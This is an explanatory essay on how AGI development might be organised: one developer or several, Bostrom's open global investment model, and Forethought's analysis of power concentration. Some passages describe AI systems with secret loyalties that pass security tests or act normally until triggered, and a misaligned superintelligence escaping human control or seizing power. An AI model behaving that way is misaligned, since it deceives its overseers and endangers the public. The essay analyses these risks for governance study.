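# One company or many: how AGI development is organised, who is included and who holds power

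## The choice between one developer and many

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It would have large effects on the economy and national security. A number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it. An open question in AI governance is who should be allowed to build it and how many developers there should be. One option is to leave the work to many competing companies, as happens now. Another is for a government to choose a single company, or set up a single project of its own, and hold back or merge the rest.

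Competing companies check one another, and customers who dislike one can switch to another. But they also push one another to move faster, and haste may be unusually dangerous with AGI. A single developer could take its time if no foreign developer were close behind, but few people outside it could check what it did.

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) discusses AGI capable enough to profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. Bostrom's wording makes it clearer why governments take an interest.

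A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time, and its lead is how far ahead it is of the next developer, in time or capability. A designated company is the one company that a government licenses or favours to develop AGI while holding back or merging the others. The host government is the government of the country where an AGI company is legally based. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI through an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would come if AI did most of the work of improving AI.

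### Number, control and ownership

People debating "one or many" often conflate the number of developers, whether companies or states run them, and who may own shares in them, but these can vary separately. Someone who fears a corporate monopoly may call for nationalisation, which would put the state in charge but still leave only one developer. Competition does not necessarily spread ownership, because five rival companies can all belong to a few founders and funds. The table gives one example for each combination, several of them from Bostrom's comparison of governance models.

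| Developers | Run by | Who may own shares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A company | Investors anywhere | "AGI Corp", the single listed company in one version of Bostrom's open global investment model |
| One | A company | A closed group | A privately held company that outruns its rivals or buys them up (hypothetical) |
| One | States | Any member state | An "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium whose member countries held shares and votes |
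| One | A state | Nobody but that state | A "Manhattan Project for AGI", after the wartime American atomic bomb programme |
| Several | Companies | Investors anywhere | Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, both on the stock market |
| Several | Companies | A closed group | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as they stood in June 2025 |
| Several | States | Outside investors too | National AI companies that sell minority stakes (hypothetical) |
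| Several | States | Nobody but each state | Rival American and Chinese national projects |

A proposal for a single developer also needs to specify where that developer would be the only one, because much of the disagreement comes from people assuming different boundaries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralising development, considers a single project for the West, which leaves out China's developers. A designated American company would likewise have no domestic competitors but would still face foreign ones, unless other governments agreed to stop them or Washington found a way to.

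The number of developers is also a separate matter from the number of people who can use what they make. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people at large hold power, and promises to put general AI into as many hands as possible (*Our principles*, 2026). One company could in principle sell to everybody. Forethought would reply that competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner and for less, while a single project would have to rely on policy for the same result, and its managers or government could reverse that policy.

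### Where the question came from

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of how this question is now framed. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), which summarises a chapter for an online reading group, reports that Bostrom asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. To do so, the project would need a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority in technology and other means sufficient for complete world domination. It might then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

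Whether a project could get so far ahead depends on how long its lead is and how fast progress is near the end. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress is slow, such a lead means little. But if, for illustration, capability grew tenfold every week in the last stretch, a rival three weeks behind on the same path would be a thousand times weaker when the leader finished.

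The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissent to the same summary, thought this unlikely. New technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and Christiano added in the discussion that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, since controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere, might be more than enough. Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking other people's. Every plan for a successful AGI company faces this risk of expropriation,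 in which a government takes a company's assets or profits, either openly or through punitive taxes and orders.

While this discussion was still theoretical, some people in Silicon Valley already had Google in mind as the dominant project. It had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. OpenAI was therefore also first conceived as one large project that would win, in what its founders considered better hands.

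By December the emphasis had moved to having many AIs rather than a few. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and no need to earn a return, and said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A copy posted the same day in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, instead ends that phrase with "as is possible safely"; the word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman argued that many AIs could together restrain a bad actor, but that nothing could restrain one vastly more powerful than everything else.

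In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander quoted and attacked that interview within a week of the announcement. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. If Dr. Good publishes everything she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and use it without testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone. Alexander granted that wide distribution makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, but he thought it reckless if AI improves quickly and is hard to control. His argument was more against open publication than against having several companies, but people who want one developer and people who want many still disagree about how fast AI will improve and how easy it will be to control.

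OpenAI's founders soon faced the risk that one person would dominate their own organisation. By 2017 they had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars, more than they expected to raise from donations, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". In September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk that the terms under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one. Their objection implied that a second developer is a weak safeguard if one person controls it. OpenAI (2024) released these emails during a lawsuit that Musk had brought against it, and the selection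 suits its side. In the same collection, however, Musk writes that his initial control "will change quickly" and foresees a board of about sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI had been founded as a counterweight to Google, but its charter in effect accepted that there might have to be fewer developers, by consent, when AGI was close.

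The promise left much unspecified, including who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, and it bound neither the rival nor any third company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as one way the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat it. They say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further.

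### The sector in December 2026

OpenAI, founded as a counterweight to Google, is now one of the three American companies with the strongest publicly available models, alongside Google and Anthropic. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. Anyone can download the weights of these models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them. As a result, many more people can use and adapt these models than the number of frontier developers suggests.

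As far as outsiders know, no government or international organisation runs its own frontier project, and none did when Bostrom wrote in 2025. The need for capital keeps the number of developers small. In July 2017 Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. Eight years later Bostrom described capital needs rising into the hundreds of billions of dollars, a scale at which few private investors can take part. The choice is therefore between one developer and a handful, which is far fewer than people usually mean by a competitive market.

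### Three tests, and the problem of safety

This section compares the arrangements on three criteria. Inclusion is how widely the world's people share in the ownership and benefits of AGI. Rivalry between states is how much an arrangement drives governments to race, threaten or sabotage one another. Concentration of power means that few people can make highly consequential decisions and few others can check them.

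An arrangement can do well on inclusion and badly on the distribution of power, or the reverse. A single company with shareholders in 150 countries would pay dividends to pensioners in Norway and Kenya, but one board would still decide which systems to release and to whom. Five companies, each owned by its founders, would divide that decision but leave almost everyone else without a share.

There is also a tension between inclusion and rivalry. Bostrom hopes that a country whose citizens own part of an American AGI company will feel less need to race against it. But the American government has security reasons to limit foreign votes and restrict exports of the most capable systems, and a state that expects to be denied those systems may build its own even if it receives dividends. As for power and rivalry, Forethought points out that pooling all Western computing capacity could lengthen the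 American lead, which would leave more time to go slowly later. But pooling would also remove the competing companies that have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and it might prompt China to pool its own capacity.

Safety differs from the other three tests because it affects whether they will matter. Researchers do not yet know how to rule out misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a misaligned superintelligence escaped human control, shares in it would be worthless and it would hardly matter which state had built it. Reducing that danger takes time, and competition may lead developers to spend less time on it. Bostrom gives the example of a frontrunner that wants to pause at a critical level of capability while its safety team tests further safeguards. If a rival is close behind, pausing may let a less scrupulous developer win the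 race.

A note in *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the same reading group, observes that this pressure has a limit. The winner of such a race also inherits whatever dangers it left in place, so a rational team would keep some precautions, though fewer than everybody would prefer. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) used a simple mathematical model and found that more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger of disaster.

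Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, doubted in the reading group that such a simple picture fits real companies. Customers may reward safe products, and work on safety may make a system more useful. Forethought adds that companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible than their competitors. Regulation could slow several companies at once, and teams inside a single project can also race each other. These are fair objections to assuming that each additional company adds risk. They are weaker against Bostrom's example of a pause, in which the developer that waits bears the disadvantage of waiting while everyone benefits.

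A single national developer would remove the domestic part of that problem, but the foreign part would remain and could grow. Forethought notes that a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

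## Open global investment: a design for one company or several

Nick Bostrom's working paper starts with who may own AGI developers and on what terms. It leaves the number of developers open, whereas a "Manhattan Project for AGI" or an international AGI agency would fix it at one. Bostrom published the first version in July 2025 and revised it at least twice in August. The August text, which also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, keeps the design and adds an appendix on the law behind it.

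Under open global investment (OGI), one or more companies develop AGI on five conditions. The companies encourage people all over the world to buy their shares. They and their governments take steps to make expropriation less likely. The companies adopt stricter internal governance than large companies usually have. They work within a government framework for responsible AI development, or in partnership with the government. States add whatever international agreements turn out to be desirable and feasible. Bostrom calls the version with a single lead company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N, which he considers closer to present reality. He intends the model for the period between today's AI and full superintelligence, after which he thinks people may need to rethink government altogether.

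### The one-company example

Bostrom's example is "AGI Corp", a listed company based in the United States. It may be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more room to put a stated mission ahead of profit. Individuals and state investment funds around the world buy its shares. If the company is new to the stock market, it arranges its first share sale to spread ownership widely. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, may also buy shares, perhaps up to a cap of, say, 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity also hold a significant stake.

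The American government then helps AGI Corp to get well ahead. It can offer subsidies, tax breaks and exemptions from regulation, and it can pass rules that hinder competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced AI chips. AGI Corp can also buy and absorb its competitors. It could probably afford to, because investors would lend to an officially favoured company on good terms while its rivals struggled. The government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. In an appendix, Bostrom mentions the blunter method of making it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence and issuing only one. The government could also press other countries to ban competing projects, or use its influence over the chip supply chain against them.

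AGI Corp stays subject to American law. The government can forbid the release of a product it considers unsafe, stop work on more advanced models until the company meets certain standards, and vet technical staff to guard against spying. In exchange, the government promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or make foreign shareholders sell. Political leaders repeat these promises from time to time and, ideally, write them into laws and treaties. AGI Corp also places a good part of its data centres abroad, as far as security allows, so that no single government could seize everything.

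Only two of the example's twelve provisions drop out when there are several companies. These are the government's help in putting AGI Corp ahead, including the rules against competitors, and the purchase of rivals with antitrust law suspended. The worldwide share sale, the country ceiling, the stricter board, the pledges and the foreign data centres all remain. The ownership scheme therefore does not need a monopoly, and a government that wanted one would have to create it by separate acts.

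### How shares can separate profit from control

AGI Corp may issue several classes of shares. Bostrom's example has three, A, B and C, which all earn profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share respectively. Class A might be open to anyone in the world. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company might give class C to "key parties" as founder shares.

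Suppose that AGI Corp issues 1,000 shares and that every share earns the same profit:

| Class | Shares issued | Part of the profits | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 1 | 900 | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 10 | 900 | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 84.7% |

Six class C shares would carry 6,000 of the 11,800 votes, so the owners of 0.6% of the company could outvote everyone else. A country that reached the 20% ceiling by buying only class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits but have only 1.7% of the votes.

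Bostrom says that the vote numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. But the share classes allow votes to be distributed differently from profits, and a host government worried about security would have good reason to use them that way. The United States might also offer class C shares in negotiations, for instance to countries that join it in restricting chip exports. At the extreme, a single "golden share" could carry a veto over certain decisions. If a government held it, Bostrom would count the arrangement as soft nationalisation and as a weaker case of his model.

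### Why build on shares at all

The first of Bostrom's three reasons is that property law already exists and works, whereas an institution invented for AGI would be untried. The appendix he added in August compares American property law with treaties. If Congress overrides a treaty with a later statute, the other parties have no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. He acknowledges exceptions. In 1935 the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the government's cancellation of contract clauses that promised payment in gold. Emergency laws also let the government freeze or seize foreign assets.

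One of the appendix's examples of a broken treaty also shows that property law can award owners compensation without returning what they lost. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, and in 1876–77, after prospectors had found gold there, the army seized the land. The Supreme Court did not rule until 1980 that this was an illegal taking, and it awarded $100 million. The tribe has refused the money because it wants the land. A foreign government that had bought AGI shares to gain a say in the technology would be in a similar position after an expropriation, since compensation would not restore its say.

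The second reason is that influential people at home and abroad who held shares in AGI Corp would have a personal motive to oppose its seizure. Bostrom also hopes that rival states would rather invest in the company than race against it, and that ownership would spread more widely than under a national project. He compares the company with American arms manufacturers. These are private, but the government controls them closely as their main customer, through security clearances, limits on foreign ownership and the power to put its own orders first. They have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically useful districts. An AGI company would probably employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs, so it would need shareholders to provide the political support that Lockheed Martin gets from its factory workers.

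This has a drawback that the paper hardly considers. A senator or minister whose savings are in AGI Corp has a motive to resist both nationalisation and a six-month halt for safety tests. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant said of Anthropic that an investor who lobbies for regulation that would lower the company's valuation does so at great personal expense. The model relies on the host government to stop the company when necessary, but the paper also recommends giving people with influence over that government a financial reason to oppose such a stop.

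The third reason is that OGI could happen soon. The companies exist, private investors and pension funds could supply the money, and the people who run AI companies would rather accept outside shareholders than nationalisation. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary for an introductory website on AI safety, estimates that setting it up would take months, compared with years for a state or international project. Many of the entries in its comparison are the website's own judgements, and this one is best read as a rough guess.

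However, AI companies have had reasons to stay off the stock market, which Bostrom lists in another appendix. The direct cost of complying with the rules, perhaps $100 million a year, is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. More importantly, a listed company must disclose information its competitors can use, it is exposed to activist investors and lawsuits, and its founders may lose control. It might also have trouble explaining to financial analysts why it had given up billions of dollars in profit on ethical grounds. Bostrom suggests several ways round these problems. A listed holding company could own a large block of an AI company that stayed private. The securities regulator could grant exemptions. The AI company could also list its shares in London or Singapore, or in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where it would have to disclose least. Listing where disclosure rules are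 weakest would widen ownership but weaken oversight, because shareholders can hardly check a company that tells them little.

### The dual veto

Under OGI, a company can decide not to build or release an AI that it thinks too risky, and its host government can block one that fails the government's standards. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto"; a state project needs only the government's approval. He argues that OGI may make extreme concentrations of power less likely, partly because of this veto and partly because a company operates in civil society, with more transparency and legal constraint than a secret project run by security agencies. In the forum discussion, he applied the idea of a dual veto to seizures of power. A government could watch for a company that tried to use AGI to take over, and a company could refuse to help a government that tried the same, though he said the issue was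 complicated.

Two vetoes are better than one only if each party can refuse the other. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances quickly, and says effective oversight may then require unusually close ties between company and government. He suggests regular meetings with a task force of experts and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, a permanent oversight board or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Such ties would let the government use its veto in time, but they would also make it harder for the company to use its own, since its managers would be refusing people they worked with closely.

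In the one-company version, AGI Corp's monopoly would also depend on a licence or antitrust waiver that the government could withdraw. This would give the government strong power over the company, even after promising never to nationalise it. The government could also depend on AGI Corp, because it would have no other supplier of AGI if the company refused a request. It is hard to say in advance which would have more power over the other, but in neither case would they be like two independent bodies checking each other.

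With several companies, the government can still veto any company's product, but each company can veto only its own. Suppose that each company, judging independently, has an 80% chance of holding back a certain dangerous product. A single company would then have a 20% chance of releasing it, but with five companies, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real companies watch one another and face the same laws, so their decisions would not be independent and the true figure could be much lower. Still, as the number of companies grows, stopping a dangerous product depends more on the government.

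Other countries would not have a veto unless one was added to the design. Bostrom sketches a technical scheme for this, in which M countries each receive a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres in the United States. The data centres keep running as long as at least N of the messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would keep running if five countries stopped sending them, but would shut down if six did. No country could halt the company alone, but any six could do so together until they were satisfied that the United States was respecting their rights as investors.

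Because the machines would be in the United States, the scheme would deter expropriation only if American engineers could not remove or bypass the switch faster than they could replace the data centres. It would also give six governments a way to stop AGI Corp for reasons unrelated to investors' rights, and the US government would surely consider that risk before agreeing to the scheme.

Bostrom's two vetoes are a simplification of how control over AI already works. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain that runs from the model to the computing power, the application and the deployment, crosses borders, and has no single organisation in charge. It calls the workable arrangement "polycentric", meaning that several partly independent centres each have their own means of control and watch one another. On this view, a good deal depends on whether a designated company would also own the other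 links, because an AGI Corp that rented its data centres and sold through other firms would face more potential refusals than one that owned every link.

### One company or many

Bostrom devotes an appendix to whether one AGI company or several would be better, and his answer depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it is basically another general-purpose technology, competition is good by default, because progress tends to be faster and customers get more for their money than they would from a monopolist. Investors who fear that one company will eventually win everything can buy shares in all the plausible winners.

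Someone who thinks AGI brings extraordinary dangers, above all a misaligned superintelligence, may not want a competitive market at all, because close competitors make it harder for the leader to pause for safety tests.

He does not say which view is right, and the paper "remains agnostic" between OGI-1 and OGI-N, partly because he thinks the number of companies makes little difference to the case for OGI. In his view, publicly traded AGI companies would spread ownership widely, soften rivalry between states and protect against extreme concentrations of power, whether there is one company or many. A government that wanted to suppress competitors would also have roughly the same tools under OGI as under a national project. One possible exception he allows is that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favour of a joint intergovernmental one than in favour of an American company,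 even one in which it could invest on equal terms.

The claim that both versions have the same advantages is the weakest part of the argument. It is plausible for ownership, since people can buy shares in one company as easily as in five, but much less plausible for concentration of power, because OGI-1 requires a government to give one company a position that no other company may challenge. Even Algon, in a friendly comparison, rates concentration of power as "low" under OGI-1 and "very low" under OGI-N.

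In one passage Bostrom leans towards a single company, though conditionally. Under OGI-N, a company can decline to make a product that it believes would harm society, but another company might make it instead if it would be profitable. So anyone who thinks that the government and the leading developer should both have substantial influence over how AGI turns out has a reason to prefer OGI-1, or at least very few companies. The argument is clearer for the developer than for the government, because a government can ban a product for five companies as well as for one, although it would have to inspect all five.

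An economic model published in *Management Science* supports the developer's half. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* makes the favourable assumptions that the dangers of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them even at the expense of profit. Even so, an organisation set up by such funders cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking companies might release, because it can reduce their use only by competing with them after release. If the result holds outside the model, well-meaning shareholders who gained control of one company out of several would achieve less than they hoped. They would need control of every company or a law that bound them all.

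Other writers on AGI governance are less neutral about the number of companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the benefit of an international project to a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and to some means of keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. OGI-1 could provide the monopoly within the United States and perhaps beyond it. Its safeguards against dictatorship are the dual veto, foreign shareholders and, if anyone built it, the switch.

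These are institutional arguments, which infer from a set of rules what each party could do and would want to do. Such reasoning can show that two choices are separable, as Bostrom's does for how AGI projects are owned and how many there are. It can correct a mistaken assumption, for example that a nationalised project would be more inclusive, when by design it would exclude everyone in other countries. It can also find a flaw in a plan before anyone tries it, such as a veto held by a company that depends on the government it is supposed to check.

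Bostrom writes that a stake in AGI Corp might "at the margin" make rival states less hurried, but the design alone cannot show whether the effect would be large enough to matter. Nor can it show how likely a president would be to keep a predecessor's promise to leave the most valuable company in history alone. Answering those questions requires evidence about how states and companies have behaved. Bostrom seems aware of this, and told LessWrong's readers that he was putting the model forward for comparison rather than out of strong conviction.

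### The debate on LessWrong

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise the enormous wealth of AGI companies' founders and early investors, and their extra influence over the future. Dai thinks these people have made human extinction more likely. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the danger.

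Bostrom replied that these people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating the results afterwards. Others could instead adjust how much they praise or blame them. Governments could also tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Such taxes would become incompatible with OGI only as rates approached 100%.

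This addresses the complaint about money better than the complaint about influence, because a tax reduces founders' fortunes but does not reduce their votes. In the example, founders might also be given the class of shares that carries 1,000 votes each. Another participant proposed diluting or redistributing existing holdings so that a few early shareholders could not dominate the voting. That would address Dai's point more directly, but it comes close to the expropriation that OGI is meant to prevent.

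One participant also suggested using liability to change incentives in advance. Under a formula by the economist Robin Hanson, a company whose AI caused certain kinds of harm would owe damages D = (M + H) × Fᴺ. H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M, which must be above 0, and F, which must be above 1. N is how many of eight aggravating conditions contributed, such as the AI improving itself, the AI intentionally deceiving people, or the owner monitoring it negligently. If F were 2 and four conditions applied, the company would owe sixteen times the sum of M and H. The damages could exceed what any company can pay, so the participant also mentioned compulsory insurance. Under OGI, all shareholders would bear the loss in proportion to their holdings, including pensioners with no real say in what the company did.

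Several critics doubted that property rights are strong enough to support the model. One pointed out that China, the second most likely home of a leading AGI company, has weaker protection for investors, more interference by the state and the party, and less independent company boards. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version of OGI would, by definition, give foreign investors reasonable confidence in their rights, so the facts about China made that version less likely but no less desirable. The logic is sound, but the case for OGI is still weaker where it is unlikely, because one of his three reasons for it is that it has a realistic chance of happening. The objection has since become more important. In an interview with GULAN Media (2026), he described the idea as cross-investment, in which Chinese investors buy shares in American AI firms "and vice versa", and that requires dependable property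 rights in both countries.

Critics raised the same doubt about the United States. According to Algon, Bostrom replied that strong demand for American assets such as government bonds implies that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. A participant who owned American assets answered that the demand was no sign of trust. Fund managers also buy into bubbles, to avoid falling behind their competitors before the bubble bursts. In any case, bond prices are evidence about whether the United States will repay ordinary debts, which reveals little about what it would do with a company that could decide a war.

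Property rights could also fail if the company became more powerful than the state that enforces them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. No court could then compel AGI Corp to count its shareholders' votes or pay their dividends. Forethought presents this as one of several possible outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and little changes. Bostrom proposes OGI only for the period before superintelligence, which partly addresses this risk. One forum participant replied that a company that became immensely powerful in that period could afterwards block any reform, making the temporary arrangement permanent.

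One critic argued that companies tend to favour the people who run them, even when ownership is wide, and that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve themselves ahead of other shareholders. Bostrom agreed that insiders can divert a company's resources, but said that officials, university heads and directors of charities also abuse their positions, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. The critic asked whether research on corruption could settle the matter. Bostrom doubted it, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusted the particular people likely to lead the companies, compared with those likely to run a government programme. This is a reasonable reply to supporters of nationalisation, but it does not help with the choice between OGI-1 and OGI-N, where the question is how much damage an untrustworthy leader could do.

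Owning a share also does not always give the investor a vote. Dai recalled that the Anthropic investment had gone through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares, whose manager would have cast the votes for everyone in it. Index fund managers also vote on behalf of their customers. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies, and compares their customers to citizens who elect representatives. The comparison overstates the customers' influence, since few people choose an index fund for the way it votes.

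Common ownership also complicates OGI-N. *Who Can Say No?* observes that the same funds own nearly every large company in the world. If they held large stakes in all the AGI companies as well, the companies would be less separate than they seem. The funds would gain little when one of their companies overtook another, which might ease a race, but they would also have less reason to want the companies to check each other.

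The last common criticism was that OGI merely endorses the status quo. Bostrom had invited this by introducing the model as "basically the status quo", or more precisely an ideal that the status quo partly approximates. One reader took the philosophy to be that companies should do as they liked. Bostrom replied that governments would still govern under OGI, by regulating companies or entering partnerships with them instead of running an AGI project themselves or handing it to an international body. He thought much of the model's use would be in discouraging moves away from the present arrangement, such as nationalisation. Another participant gave requiring AGI companies to list their shares as a concrete step towards the ideal.

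A sharper version of the charge is that OGI can accommodate almost any amendment. When a critic proposed banning harmful but profitable AI products and offering public prizes for beneficial ones, Bostrom replied that OGI allowed both. The critic agreed that it literally did, but noted that Bostrom also recommends OGI because it needs no massive public funding and pleases the companies' present leaders. A version with heavy public spending and strict limits on profit would lose those advantages and need a new argument. Bostrom answered that governments would be free to spend or not, and that company leaders would still prefer public investment to being shut down or nationalised. His answer covers the public spending but not the limits on profit, which those leaders would object to most.

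The model does not cover stopping AGI completely, and Bostrom accepted that anyone who wants that should look elsewhere, because the paper only compares ways of developing AGI. He also said that every governance model shares the problem of an AGI that tries to take over on its own initiative. A researcher who works on plans for an international halt disagreed, since a halt would prevent anyone from building such a system. Bostrom thinks people are more likely to succeed in aligning AI than in shutting it down.

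## How the number of developers affects the concentration of power

Bostrom expects open ownership to guard against extreme concentrations of power whether there is one AGI company or several. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think the number matters a lot. In a note on a single Western project, published in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, they consider what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They use "single project" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Several companies under one strict regulator would still count as several projects.

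### Three routes to concentrated power

A merged project would hold the computers, staff and money that rival companies now divide between them. It would also lose the outsiders best able to expose any deception, because rival laboratories know how such systems work and gain customers if they can show that a competitor has lied about one. Competition gives each company some reason to prove that its AI serves its users and does not secretly favour its makers.

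Everyone outside the project would have worse AI. Hadshar and Davidson expect later systems to let people shape their lives on a scale that nobody can manage today, so losing access would mean losing real power. In the online discussion of the note, one of them described how a dominant project could make money without sharing much, by selling older models at a large mark-up and keeping the newest for itself to widen its lead. A newspaper, court or opposition party that could buy only the older models would struggle to question what the project was doing with the newer ones.

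The project would also grow closer to the government. The president has limited time, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely the White House can work with each. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, but both sides would lose some independence, which would weaken the dual veto in Bostrom's model.

Merging AGI projects would add less to the concentration of power if one company would have pulled far ahead anyway. Careful design could also limit the concentration. For instance, the law could bar the merged project from lobbying or buying media companies, and require it to publish its risk analyses. But Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan they consider nearly robust enough, and they ask what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power.

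### How one developer could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the extreme case in *AI-enabled coups*, arguing that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. In Forethought's summary of the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

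Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decisions, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only the person at the top, that obstacle would disappear.

The loyalty could be open, for example if a head of state ordered the army's AI to answer to one office. It could also be secret, with the system hiding a bias towards its developers or some other small group. Such a system might give advice that subtly favours the group, or behave normally until the group gives it instructions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a military robot that passes its security tests despite a secret loyalty, so that the armed forces would install the plotters' system themselves.

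A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues describe how senior officials in a company or government could then use superhuman planning, persuasion and hacking to build up their power until a coup became possible.

A single developer would make each of these steps easier. If a government can buy from several companies, one corrupted model runs only some of its systems, and a second company's model can help inspect the first. With one supplier, the models used by every ministry and army unit could have the same hidden loyalty, and fewer independent experts would be able to find it. The developer would have no competition to force it to release its best model, and fewer people outside the plot would hold comparable power.

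The number of developers matters less when the person trying to seize power is a head of state. A president with emergency powers could demand obedience from five companies as well as from one, although five sets of executives and engineers would have the chance to refuse or tell others about the demand. Hadshar and Davidson also acknowledge in a footnote that in a fierce race, a chief executive can more easily justify skipping the internal checks that would stop someone from building a secret loyalty into an AI. More developers may therefore create more chances to install a secret loyalty, but also mean that more people are able to discover it.

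Most of the remedies would work with either one developer or several. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider access to frontier systems, principles for how governments use AI, and stronger oversight of the projects. Only one of their proposals, that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, requires several developers.

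Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the report describes a chain of plausible steps without evidence of how often they succeed. The most convincing step is that people could no longer block a coup by refusing to help, because the need for willing subordinates is a familiar limit on rulers. It is less certain that plotters could control the AI they had built. One commenter on the report noted that anyone who orders an AI to seize power must trust it with the means to do so, and will have few people left to restrain it. On that view, an attempted coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, so a safeguard against one danger would help with the other.

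### Theft of model weights

Hadshar and Davidson think that, all else being equal, a single project would protect its model weights from theft better than several projects would. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably the best protection the government could give. But it would also be a more valuable target. Other governments would learn from its creation how much Washington believed was at stake, so serious attacks might come sooner, before the defences were ready.

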